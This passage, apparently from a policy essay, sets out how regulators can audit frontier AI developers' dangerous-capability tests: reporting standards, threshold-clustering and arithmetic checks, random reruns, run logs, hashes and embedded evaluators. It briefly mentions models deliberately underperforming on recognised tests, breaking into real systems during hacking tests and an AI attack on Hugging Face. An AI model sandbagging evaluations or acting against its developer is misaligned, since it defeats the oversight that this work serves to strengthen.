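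The decision is very fragile, because breaking into one more network would have put the model on the threshold. Two more attempts at each of the 25 unbroken networks would make 50 attempts. Even with only a 2 per cent chance on each, the model would get into at least one more network about 64 per cent of the time. The regulator should order those attempts and stop relying on the developer's hacking assessment until it has the results. The developer can't use its safety margin to cover the missing attempts, because it reserved that margin for tools built after release. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a limit on computing costs that nobody thought to report. But if emails show that staff chose three attempts after seeing what result five would give, the regulator should stop relying on the whole assessment.

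The last developer refuses to let anyone rerun its test of whether its model helps with biological weapons, because the tasks and answers are hazardous. It may well be right, and that would justify limiting who sees the test, but not excluding a cleared government scientist working on the developer's premises. METR had to leave most of its best evidence out of its November report on Anthropic, but its researchers had at least seen that evidence.

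Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification. The inference should usually be modest. Suppose 20 per cent of such tests have a serious fault, and developers refuse a rerun for 60 per cent of the faulty tests and 30 per cent of the sound ones. A refusal then raises the chance of a serious fault from 20 per cent to about 33 per cent, so the test is still probably sound. The regulator should first offer a supervised rerun. If the developer also refuses that, the regulator should stop relying on the developer's biology assessment, because it cannot find out whether the test would have revealed a danger. It should do so without accusing the developer of dishonesty.

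### Objections to withdrawal

Developers may hide their mistakes if they would lose the regulator's trust by admitting them. The worry is realistic, because much of what outsiders know about failures inside these companies comes from the companies. Anthropic itself disclosed the eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap affected contractors' conversations with its models. The blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) credits the company with voluntarily revealing alarming facts.

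A regulator can reward candour by waiving or reducing penalties. It must still stop relying on a test it knows to be broken, but it can resume sooner if the developer reports the fault itself and arranges the rerun. The incentive to report also depends on the chance of getting caught. If disclosing a fault costs a developer €2 million in reruns and delay, and the regulator would find a hidden fault 10 per cent of the time, hiding it pays unless discovery would cost more than €20 million. With better detection, the regulator can deter concealment with smaller penalties.

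Outside scrutiny can also reveal faults the developer didn't know about. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that, while preparing material for METR, the company came across a set of transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

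*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that developers will largely have to accept the legal and reputational risks of opening their records. It suggests confidentiality agreements and procedures for handling information that a court orders the evaluator to disclose.

Developers may also choose tests that are easy to repeat over tests that matter. A multiple-choice quiz gives nearly the same score every time, while an uplift trial with ten chemists doesn't. If a regulator punished every failed repeat, developers would favor quizzes. The regulator can reduce this problem by expecting only as much repeatability as each kind of test allows. For the uplift trial, it could ask for the original answers and have new experts grade them. It should also treat the loss of an important test as a failing in its own right, because a quiz that a dangerous model could fail for trivial reasons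 gives little assurance that it would have revealed a danger. Some pressure to choose repeatable tests would remain, because a regulator can quickly check whether two scores match, but experts may argue for years about whether a test measures the right thing.

A regulator that withdraws its reliance can shift the burden of proof to the developer without having its own laboratory. Withdrawal would achieve little more than a public statement of distrust if the regulator had no evaluators to call on and no power to impose conditions. But if it can treat the model as above the threshold and require the corresponding protections, the developer has a reason to pay for a credible outside test. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a level 2 audit at roughly $1 million or more, which is small compared with the cost of a delayed release.

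Gyges objects that a developer can revoke METR's authority, and the same objection applies here. A developer that has just lost its regulator's trust may be especially tempted to revoke its evaluator's authority, so the regulator should restore reliance only if the evaluator keeps its access.

Good evaluators are also scarce. *Key Institutional Considerations* accepts that developers' internal testing is sometimes enough. It cites a survey whose respondents thought independent verifiers were most useful where harm would be severe or hard to reverse, or where existing oversight fell short. A regulator with only two or three evaluators could send them first to the risk areas where it no longer relies on developers' assessments and where harm would be hardest to undo.

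## Finding failings in what developers report

A regulator with few evaluators can start by reading the documents it already has. Without access to the model, an analyst who knows where to look can find vague methods, missing tests and even impossible scores in them.

### STREAM, a standard for reporting tests

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for reporting automated chemical and biological tests. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The criteria fall into six groups:

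| Group | Criteria | Example of what a developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would suggest that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions the model answered, and how testers chose them if they used only some |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which version of the model they tested, and with which safeguards |
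| Performance | 3 | The number of runs and the uncertainty in the score |
| Baseline | 5 | How well human experts did, and who they were |
| Interpretation | 5 | What result would have changed the conclusion |

No single test has to meet all 28, because some are alternatives. For example, three apply only when people grade the answers, and three apply only when a model does.

A developer gets half a point for meeting the minimum version of each criterion and one point for meeting the fuller version. For the criterion on thresholds, the minimum is to state whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability. To get the full point, the developer must also give the score ranges, justify them and state whether it chose them before or after running the test.

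Under STREAM, a developer can withhold hazardous details without losing points if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government institute, that vouches for them in the report. The developer gets no credit for information published elsewhere, so it loses points if it leaves out human scores that a test's designers have already published. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for honestly describing a useless test.

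### What three model reports left out

Reed and colleagues, who all helped to write STREAM, used it to grade the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They took one report per company, and only from companies that had promised to test for these risks and had published enough to grade, so their sample shows some of the industry's best reporting at the time. Two of them graded most tests separately, but only one did the first grading of the Gemini tests. All three then settled disagreements together and invited the companies to object.

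For o3, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria on ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 on a set of long questions about creating biological threats. Anthropic's best result on any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. The companies had different strengths. On the virology test, for example, only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, but it left out human scores. Of the study's 23 overall criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one company and eight were fully met by at least one, so each company could have improved a good deal by copying the others.

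None of them met the remaining seven, which include giving an example question. Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions" but gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to plan an attack or only recall facts. No company gave full details of its elicitation either.

The companies also didn't specify what results would have falsified their conclusions. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but not how it would combine them. If a model passed three of six thresholds, a reader wouldn't know whether Anthropic should have rated the risk higher, and the company could defend either answer afterwards. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole. They suggest that developers publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk, and say developers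 could still revise that set.

The three reports came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM, so the companies couldn't have followed it. That is a weaker excuse for leaving out example questions, because the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, had already recommended including one, with any hazardous details removed, in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* in March 2025. OpenAI had published redacted examples the year before.

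### Whether reporting has improved since

Nobody appears to have repeated the study on reports from 2026, and other assessments from this year measure slightly different things. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a panel of seven experts gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, the highest grade any developer got, and gave DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai and Alibaba an F. The grade also covers outside testing and rewards for people who report security flaws, so it doesn't show whether developers now describe their methods better.

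*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that seven of nine companies published quantitative safety results and six compared versions of their models. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the results were for the model customers were using.

The largest survey comes from *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a system that gathers published test results and flags missing information. It covers about 102,000 results, mostly from general tests of ability. At least one basic setting, such as the temperature or the limit on answer length, was missing for 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, test and scoring method. In 180 cases, the survey included results from both the developer and an outsider. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6 per cent on average. Because software and volunteers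 collect the data, a setting published only deep in a long PDF may count as missing. The zero is therefore better evidence that developers' settings are hard to find than that developers never publish them.

Some reports are more detailed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) specifies three full runs of every automated test and a limit of 65,536 tokens per response. It also discloses that some models had copied a stray dollar sign into their answers. The marking software would have treated those answers as missing, so the testers removed the sign for every model. In 2025, Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, but the evidence from 2026 is too mixed to confirm that.

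Reports by outside evaluators also have gaps. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports by developers and outside organisations from 0 to 2 on several kinds of information. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid.

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, addresses these two weak areas. SecureBio, which helped write it, says it discloses its funding, which model versions it could test and whether any redactions affect its conclusions. For GPT-5.5, SecureBio reported testing two checkpoints from 2 to 9 April 2026 with the biological content filters off. AEF-1 mainly covers an evaluator's independence and access, while STREAM covers the details of a test. Both depend on organisations choosing to follow them, whereas Evaluation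 Cards can flag gaps in any published result.

A regulator can also run four checks of its own on the documents.

### Listing tests against models

For the first check, the regulator makes a table with a row for each test and a column for each model. In each cell, it records the number of questions, the answer format, the grader, the number of attempts, the token limit and the human baseline. An empty cell may mean the developer has dropped a test, and a cell that differs from others in its row may mean the developer has altered one.

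Here is a simple version for two of Anthropic's models. The Opus 4 column comes from Reed and colleagues and the Sonnet 4.5 column from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025):

| Biology test | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | What to ask Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Listed | Listed | Were the questions and format the same? |
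| Long-form virology tasks | Listed | Listed | Were the grader and number of attempts the same? |
| LAB-Bench subset | Listed, with four parts | Listed | Were all four parts included? |
| Creative biology | Listed | Listed | Were the questions the same? |
| Short computational biology tasks | Listed | Listed | Were the tools the same? |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Listed | Not listed | Did you stop running it, and why? |
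| Evading DNA synthesis screening | Not listed | Listed | Is this test new? |

The 33-question test seems to have disappeared. Anthropic may have dropped it because models had begun to do too well on it, or the summary may simply leave it out. Likewise, the screening test may look new only because Reed and colleagues didn't grade it for Opus 4.

Another example is OpenAI's tests of how well its models do AI research. The July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's list includes interview questions for research engineers. The November edition lacks them and adds MLE-Bench and OpenAI-Proof Q&A, but its numbering jumps from 3 to 5, so an entry may have gone missing. A regulator should therefore fill in its table from the developers' own reports.

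It also needs to record the details of each test, because a test can change while keeping its name, as OpenAI's virology test seems to have done.

The column headings need exact version names too. Abraham and Bucknall note that DeepSeek has offered a model called "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 but has replaced the model behind that name several times. Only two of the nine companies they studied published a full list of which version each such name referred to.

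### Comparing editions of a document

Developers sometimes revise a document after publishing it, so the regulator should save a copy on the first day and compare it with later editions. It can automate much of this with a hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if anything in the file does. A new hash may only mean that the file was saved in a different format, so the regulator then compares the text of the two editions, picks out any changes to scores, methods or conclusions, and checks whether the developer has announced them.

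In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of successive versions of developers' safety frameworks, the documents that set capability thresholds and commit developers to testing for them. Zhu then checked whether each developer's own account of the revision mentioned the important changes. By a strict standard, under which the account had to make clear what had changed and in which direction, developers left out 64 per cent of them. By a lenient standard, which accepted a mention of the general kind of commitment, they left out 30 per cent. Developers were also more likely to leave out changes that weakened a commitment (70 per cent by the strict standard) than changes that strengthened one (52 per cent).

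An AI model did the first round of coding, and Zhu individually reviewed about a third of it. No second person coded the commitments independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Zhu also excluded model reports, and developers may be more careful or less careful with those.

Zhu's practical lesson is to ask for a redline, a copy with every change marked. Anthropic publishes one with each revision of its main safety framework. In the one such revision that Zhu traced in full, the redline showed all five important changes, while the accompanying notes did not identify two of them by the strict standard. Regulators also need their own archive, because Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced without giving the new version a new label. For another safety document, Anthropic listed the changes across four versions but had withdrawn the first three, so nobody could check the list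 against them.

The same comparison works between one model's report and the next. In the earlier example, a developer cut its hacking test from five attempts per network to three without mentioning it. If the previous report specified five attempts and the new one gives no number, a regulator comparing the two would notice the omission and could ask about it.

### Looking for scores just below thresholds

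A developer that adjusts its tests until a model passes will tend to produce scores just below its thresholds. A single such score, like Mythos 5's 0.77 on a virology task with a threshold of 0.80, could easily be a coincidence, so a regulator has to look at many results together.

The first step is to collect every score that has a published threshold, adding any safety margin the developer applies. The next is to count how many scores fall within, say, five points of the threshold on either side. Suppose 14 do, 12 below and 2 above. If each were equally likely to fall on either side, 12 or more would land below only about 0.6 per cent of the time.

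But they may not be equally likely. Developers often set thresholds above what their current models can do, and they may hold back a model that crosses one, so its score might never appear in a report. The regulator should therefore make the same count for tests where crossing the threshold has no consequences. If 7 of 14 scores fall below the threshold on those tests, the gap between 12 and 7 is much weaker evidence, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 5 per cent of the time. That would justify asking for the test records, but not accusing anyone.

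The check is weak when there are very few scores. If only four scores are close to a threshold, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all four are below it even when nobody has cheated. Several scores from one model are also weaker evidence than the same number from different models, because a single fault could have affected them all. The check also assumes that the developer set its thresholds in advance. If it chose them after seeing the results, it could have put them well above every score, and no scores would cluster just below them.

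### Checking the arithmetic

Some scores are impossible given the number of questions. Suppose a developer reports that a model scored exactly 50 per cent on a 33-question test in which every answer is either right or wrong. In a single run, the two closest possible scores are

$$\frac{16}{33}\approx 48.5\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{17}{33}\approx 51.5\%$$

The developer must have done something else, and the most likely explanation is that it averaged several runs:

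| Runs | Total answers | Closest possible averages | Could it appear as "50%"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 48.5%, 51.5% | No |
| 2 | 66 | 50% | Yes |
| 3 | 99 | 49.49%, 50.51% | No, they round to 49% and 51% |
| 4 | 132 | 50% | Yes |
| 5 | 165 | 49.7%, 50.3% | Yes, after rounding |

An average of exactly 50 per cent requires an even number of runs. Reporting the best of several attempts at each question wouldn't produce it, because the result would still be a whole number of questions out of 33. The developer may instead have given part marks or removed a faulty question, since 16 out of 32 is exactly 50 per cent. All of these are legitimate, but they affect how much a reader should trust the score. If the developer removed a question, for example, the regulator should ask whether it did so before or after seeing the model's answer.

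Reported scores are often averages of several runs. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), about a Meta coding model, notes that its scores combine repeated runs. The check can also reveal averaging a reader might not expect. Vals AI gave Claude Fable 5 93.18 per cent on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions. That is about 184.5 correct answers, so Vals AI probably averaged two runs.

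The check works best on small tests. It can rule out a score rounded to a whole percentage only when there are fewer than about 100 answers in total, or fewer than about 1,000 if the score is given to one decimal place. A single run of the 350-question virology test could produce any whole percentage.

A regulator can also check the margin of error. For a single run of a 40-question test with a score near 50 per cent, the simple formula gives a margin of about 15 points either way. A developer that reports a margin of 3 points may have made a mistake, or may have measured only how much the score varies when the same questions are repeated many times.

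Most mismatches will be harmless. Ghosh and colleagues report 101,843 results in their summary and 101,955 in the main text, and 10 interviews in one place and 12 in another. They probably updated one part of the paper and forgot the other, and the developer of a long model report could easily do the same.

### Hidden runs and false reports

None of these checks would catch a developer that ran a test five times and reported only the lowest score. Developers could partly remedy this by registering their plans before testing, and *PREP-Eval v1.0* is a protocol for doing so. If a developer registers six tests and reports five, the regulator knows which one to ask about. But the regulator wouldn't learn about runs made before the developer registered the plan, and registration seems rare. Ghosh and colleagues' records have a field for a link to a registered plan, and it was empty for all 635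 tests.

A complete report can also be false. A developer that invented its results could meet every STREAM criterion and choose a score that was possible on 33 questions. A developer could also rig a test and report the results truthfully. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which manipulated both its emissions data and the testing of its diesel cars.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because published reports leave a written record that regulators can use if the claims turn out to be wrong. That argument holds only if the claims are specific enough to disprove and someone later finds the truth. A developer that reports only "below threshold" has said little that anyone could disprove. The regulator should therefore ask it to confirm in writing how many times it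 ran each test, including any runs it left out of the report. If the answer is false, a single log file could prove it, and in the EU the developer could be fined for giving a false answer to a formal request.

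## Finding failings by rerunning tests and inspecting records

A regulator can use that log file only if it has a right to see it. The EU's AI Office now has that right. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Office run its own evaluations of general-purpose models, and a regulation that the Commission adopted in July 2026 sets out how much access its testers can get. Testing bodies in Britain and the United States still need the developer's permission.

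### What the EU can demand

The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for evaluating a model. The AI Office can test a model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act, but only if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It can also test one to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. The formal requests for information that the Office sent in August could therefore be a first step toward testing, because it can ask for access to a model if the developer's answers are insufficient.

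*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what the European Commission can ask for, including the model's weights, its source code, the servers it runs on, and the means to inspect and change its state during a conversation. The access can match what the developer gives its own employees, and may go further. The Commission can also set a minimum speed and capacity. Without one, a developer could ruin a long agent test by limiting how fast testers can query the model. Developers must make sure that no technical constraint materially impedes the evaluation. A developer that left a hidden safeguard like Fable 5's switched on would probably break that rule.

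The Commission can also require a developer to switch off any logging of the testers' work, as far as the evaluation needs it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators and developers need privacy from each other, and explores cryptographic and hardware-based ways to provide it. A developer that can read a regulator's questions could train on them or work out what the regulator suspects. But with logging off, only the regulator will have a record of the run, so it has to keep a complete one in case the two sides later dispute a score. The developer also wouldn't notice if a thief were using the regulator's account.

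If the Commission moves towards a fine, the developer gets at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. The developer can name outside lawyers and technical experts, who can normally see the unredacted documents on the file, except the Commission's internal ones, but may not share them with the developer. That should let the experts challenge a rerun without the test questions ending up in the developer's training data. In urgent cases the Commission can act before it opens proceedings, and can keep a model off the market. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence shows, at first sight, that the developer has infringed the Act, so a poor test score wouldn't be enough by itself.

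In the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office calls its technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice". It expects to intensify them and to keep its formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't sufficient. According to Lawfare, the closest precedent is the EU's rules for large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of those rules taking effect, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Dialogue can still have enforceable results, because the Commission can make a developer's commitments to address a systemic risk legally binding. A promise to keep every tested checkpoint for two years would be a good commitment to make binding.

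Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within NIST, can't compel a developer to hand over a model. They can negotiate access before release, test the public version afterwards, and offer something developers want, such as knowledge of classified threats. They can also publish better methods. But a developer can refuse access or allow only four days for testing. California's law makes a refusal slightly more visible by requiring large developers to disclose whether outside evaluators took part in their assessments.

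### How much access a check needs

More access lets a regulator find more kinds of failing:

| Access | What a regulator can check | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Whether customers get a model that behaves as reported | Abilities behind refusals and filters |
| A helpful-only version, with its written reasoning | Underlying ability, and some signs that the model suspects a test | Whether the developer tested this version |
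| The tested checkpoint, tasks and scaffold | Whether the reported score is reproducible | Runs the developer left out |
| Run logs, training records and earlier checkpoints | Hidden runs, changes of method, and problems that began in training | Decisions nobody wrote down |
| Employee-like access, including staff and internal messages | Why the testers stopped, and who knew about a problem | Whatever staff don't know or won't say |

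Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need what the last row describes. Until recently, they often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. But a model that acts against its developer's wishes could do serious damage while only the company is using it. The risk also depends on whether the company monitors all the places where it runs the model, which nobody can learn by questioning the model. Apollo's example is an attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose long before the final checkpoint, so testing that checkpoint could not have caught it.

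That is a strong argument about misbehaviour during training. It is weaker for the invented developer's 30 per cent score, because a regulator checking only whether the score is reproducible needs what the third row lists and perhaps the logs. The July regulation requires access to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. This is also good for security, because a regulator that never holds the weights cannot leak them or have them stolen.

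### Running a test again

Rerunning a test requires preserving the checkpoint, scaffold, task files, grader and settings the developer used. Saving storage space is a weak reason to delete a checkpoint, because a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes and would fit on an ordinary hard drive.

The regulator should choose at random which tests to repeat, after it has received the developer's results. If the developer knew the choice in advance, it could take more care over those tests than the others. The regulator should draw from the developer's run logs and plans as well as its report, so that it can pick tests that the developer ran but left out of the report.

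Suppose a developer has run 20 evaluations, 3 of them faulty, and the regulator reruns 5. The chance of picking at least one faulty test is

$$1-\frac{17}{20}\times\frac{16}{19}\times\frac{15}{18}\times\frac{14}{17}\times\frac{13}{16}\approx 0.60$$

The chance rises with the number of reruns, but it depends at least as much on how many tests are faulty:

| Tests rerun | 1 of 20 faulty | 3 of 20 faulty | 6 of 20 faulty |
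|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 60% | 87% |
| 8 | 40% | 81% | 98% |
| 11 | 55% | 93% | over 99% |

Five random reruns are therefore a decent way to detect widespread carelessness but a poor way to find a single bad test. The figures also assume that rerunning a faulty test always exposes the fault. If it does so only 70 per cent of the time, the 60 per cent figure falls to about 45 per cent.

But developers release several models a year, so a developer tempted to cut corners has to consider future draws as well as the current one. If the same 3 tests stay faulty through four releases and the regulator makes a fresh draw each time, it has about a 97 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. If each rerun of a faulty test has a 70 per cent chance of exposing the fault, the regulator has about a 91 per cent chance of catching at least one.

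A regulator can improve its odds of catching important faults by rerunning a larger share of the tests that matter most. Suppose 3 of 20 tests are faulty and the release decision depends on 6 of the 20. The regulator could rerun 3 of those 6 and 2 of the other 14, choosing at random within each group. If all the faulty tests are among the important 6, it will rerun at least one of them 95 per cent of the time. If they are all among the other 14, the chance drops to 40 per cent, but those faults are less likely to change the decision.

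For each test it has drawn, the regulator should first repeat the reported method exactly, even if it thinks the method is poor. It should then try harder, with a larger token budget, more attempts, a second scaffold or some fine-tuning. If the reported method gives about 30 per cent again and harder elicitation gives 46, the developer reported its test accurately but didn't try hard enough. If the reported method itself gives 46, something is wrong with the report or the checkpoint, and the regulator needs the logs. If the regulator started with its own best method, it would get 46 in both cases and couldn't tell them apart.

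If a regulator reruns a test and gets a score far below the developer's, the regulator has probably set something up wrong. The regulator should ask the developer's engineers for help before publishing anything.

### When the regulator's score is higher

Suppose the developer reports 30 per cent on 200 questions, and the regulator gets 46 per cent on 100 comparable questions of its own. Allowing for sampling error in both scores, the gap is

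$$\frac{46-30}{\sqrt{\frac{30\times70}{200}+\frac{46\times54}{100}}}=\frac{16}{5.9}\approx 2.7\ \text{standard errors}$$

If only chance separated the two scores, a gap this large in either direction would appear about 0.7 per cent of the time, so the regulator can be fairly confident that something else contributed to it. The gap would also matter for the decision, because with the ten-point margin the developer's score comes to 40 per cent, below the 50 per cent threshold, and the regulator's comes to 56 per cent, above it.

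But the 0.7 per cent isn't the probability that the developer is honest, because an honest developer's score could differ from the regulator's for reasons other than chance. The regulator may have written easier questions, used a better scaffold or received a different checkpoint. The model may also have recognised the developer's test and deliberately underperformed, but not recognised the regulator's.

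If related questions make the true standard error 50 per cent larger, the gap is only about 1.8 standard errors, which would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time. A regulator that makes 20 such comparisons has about a 13 per cent chance of finding at least one gap of 2.7 standard errors or more when nothing is wrong, so it should be more cautious about a gap it found by searching through many comparisons.

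Two more runs would narrow down the explanation. The regulator can put its own questions through the developer's method, and the developer's questions through its own. The results might look like this:

| | Developer's 200 questions | Regulator's 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's method | 30% | 33% |
| Regulator's method | 42% | 46% |

Here the method accounts for 12 or 13 of the 16 points, and the questions account for the other 3 or 4, which could easily be chance. The developer's report was accurate but its elicitation was weak, so the regulator should look for the same weakness in the developer's other tests. The top left cell matters most, and the regulator has to fill it by running the test, not by copying the number from the report. If the regulator gets 44 per cent there, the problem is in the report itself.

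### Run logs

A developer that ran its test five times and reported the lowest score will have left records of the extra runs. One full run of the network test, with five attempts at each of 40 networks and up to 10 million tokens per attempt, produces 200 transcripts and uses up to 2 billion tokens. Five full runs produce 1,000 transcripts and use up to 10 billion tokens. If someone deleted 800 of the transcripts, the software that allocates the company's computing time would still have a record of the extra jobs, and the accounts department might too. The regulator can therefore compare these records with the number of transcripts before reading any of them.

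Extra runs are often innocent. Scaffolds crash, engineers try a test on ten tasks before launching the full version, and staff get settings wrong. The regulator wants to know whether staff recorded their reason for discarding a run before they saw its score. If all the discarded runs had high scores, "environment bug" is not a very convincing explanation.

Reading transcripts takes much longer than counting them, so the regulator can read a random sample. If the developer had wrongly marked 10 of 200 successful break-ins as failures, a sample of 50 transcripts would include at least one of those 10 about 95 per cent of the time. This check needs no access to the model, so it is the best one available when the developer has withdrawn or deleted the checkpoint.

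Logs may be incomplete even when nobody has tampered with them. Anthropic's first search for cases in which its models had broken into real systems missed a set of transcripts. A regulator should ask how the developer knows that it has found all its logs, and try to find any that it hasn't listed.

### Registered plans and fingerprints

Logs can also reveal runs that a developer made before it registered its plan. If the developer registered the plan for the network test on 10 March and the logs show a full run on 6 March, the regulator can ask about the earlier run. A useful plan specifies the checkpoint, the tasks, the number of attempts, the token limit, the grader and the rule for discarding a run. If testers must depart from the plan, they can add a dated note.

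If a plan contains hazardous details, the developer can prove when it wrote the plan without making it public. It publishes only the file's cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, which the regulator can check against the plan it later receives.

An outsider can guess a short plan from its hash. If the only unknown is whether the developer will make three attempts or five, the outsider can hash both versions and see which one matches. The developer should therefore add a long random string to the file before hashing it. A dishonest developer could also publish the hashes of a strict plan and a lenient one, then reveal whichever suited its results. The regulator can prevent this by accepting only one plan for each test and model.

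The same technique works for models. If the developer records a hash of the weights on the day of the test, the regulator can check months later whether the stored checkpoint and the released model have those same weights. A match is strong evidence that they do, but a mismatch may only mean that the developer saved the weights in a more compact format. The hash also doesn't cover the software around the model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had identical weights, so they could have had identical hashes, yet one refused requests that the other would answer. The developer should also record the filters, the scaffold and the standing instructions.

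Customers still can't confirm that the model answering them is the one with the published fingerprint, since they never see the weights. They would need proof of which model the developer's servers are running, which the hardware-based approaches are meant to provide. A regulator with access to the servers can check directly.

### What staff know

Logs record what staff ran, but often not why they stopped. A regulator can interview the engineers separately about who chose the number of attempts, when, and which scores they had already seen, then check the answers against the dates in the logs. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

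Developers may want to control these conversations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms under which Apollo is now working inside OpenAI. Apollo can't publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule is partly justified because an engineer may be wrong in casual conversation. But it also gives OpenAI time to prepare an answer when an unprepared one would be most useful.

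Some information will reach a regulator only if an employee brings it. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. *被OpenAI解雇后，三名安全研究员联名公开信曝光内幕* (机器之心, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, allegedly by sharing confidential material with an outside safety evaluator without following established procedures. The three later said they feared that OpenAI was retreating from its promise to give evaluators access.

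Outsiders can't judge that dispute without knowing what the three shared, but it does show a gap in the law. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It doesn't protect reports to a private evaluator, even one working inside the company at its invitation. The EU's whistleblower directive, which covers breaches of the AI Act, likewise mainly protects reports made inside the company or to an authority. An engineer who knows about four hidden runs is therefore safer telling the AI Office than telling METR, and a regulator should make sure engineers know this.

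### Evaluators inside companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started. The team has six people, who have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its results, but Anthropic can require some redactions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

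The first large product of this access, METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, appeared without most of its best evidence. METR added that some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Employee-like access helped METR reach a view but did much less to help readers check it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

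| Organisation | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then possibly its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, unpaid, with staff whom OpenAI has approved |
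| Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

Mowshowitz was glad to see the programme and thought OpenAI had picked credible partners, but concluded it didn't meet Altman's commitment. He thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

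Transluce's terms are the most fully described. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can request redactions, but the complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and it isn't allowed to publish any results about that model. This restriction could hide what a regulator most needs to know, because a developer's most capable model is often unreleased.

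Critics told NPR that the scopes were too narrow and that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to more people.

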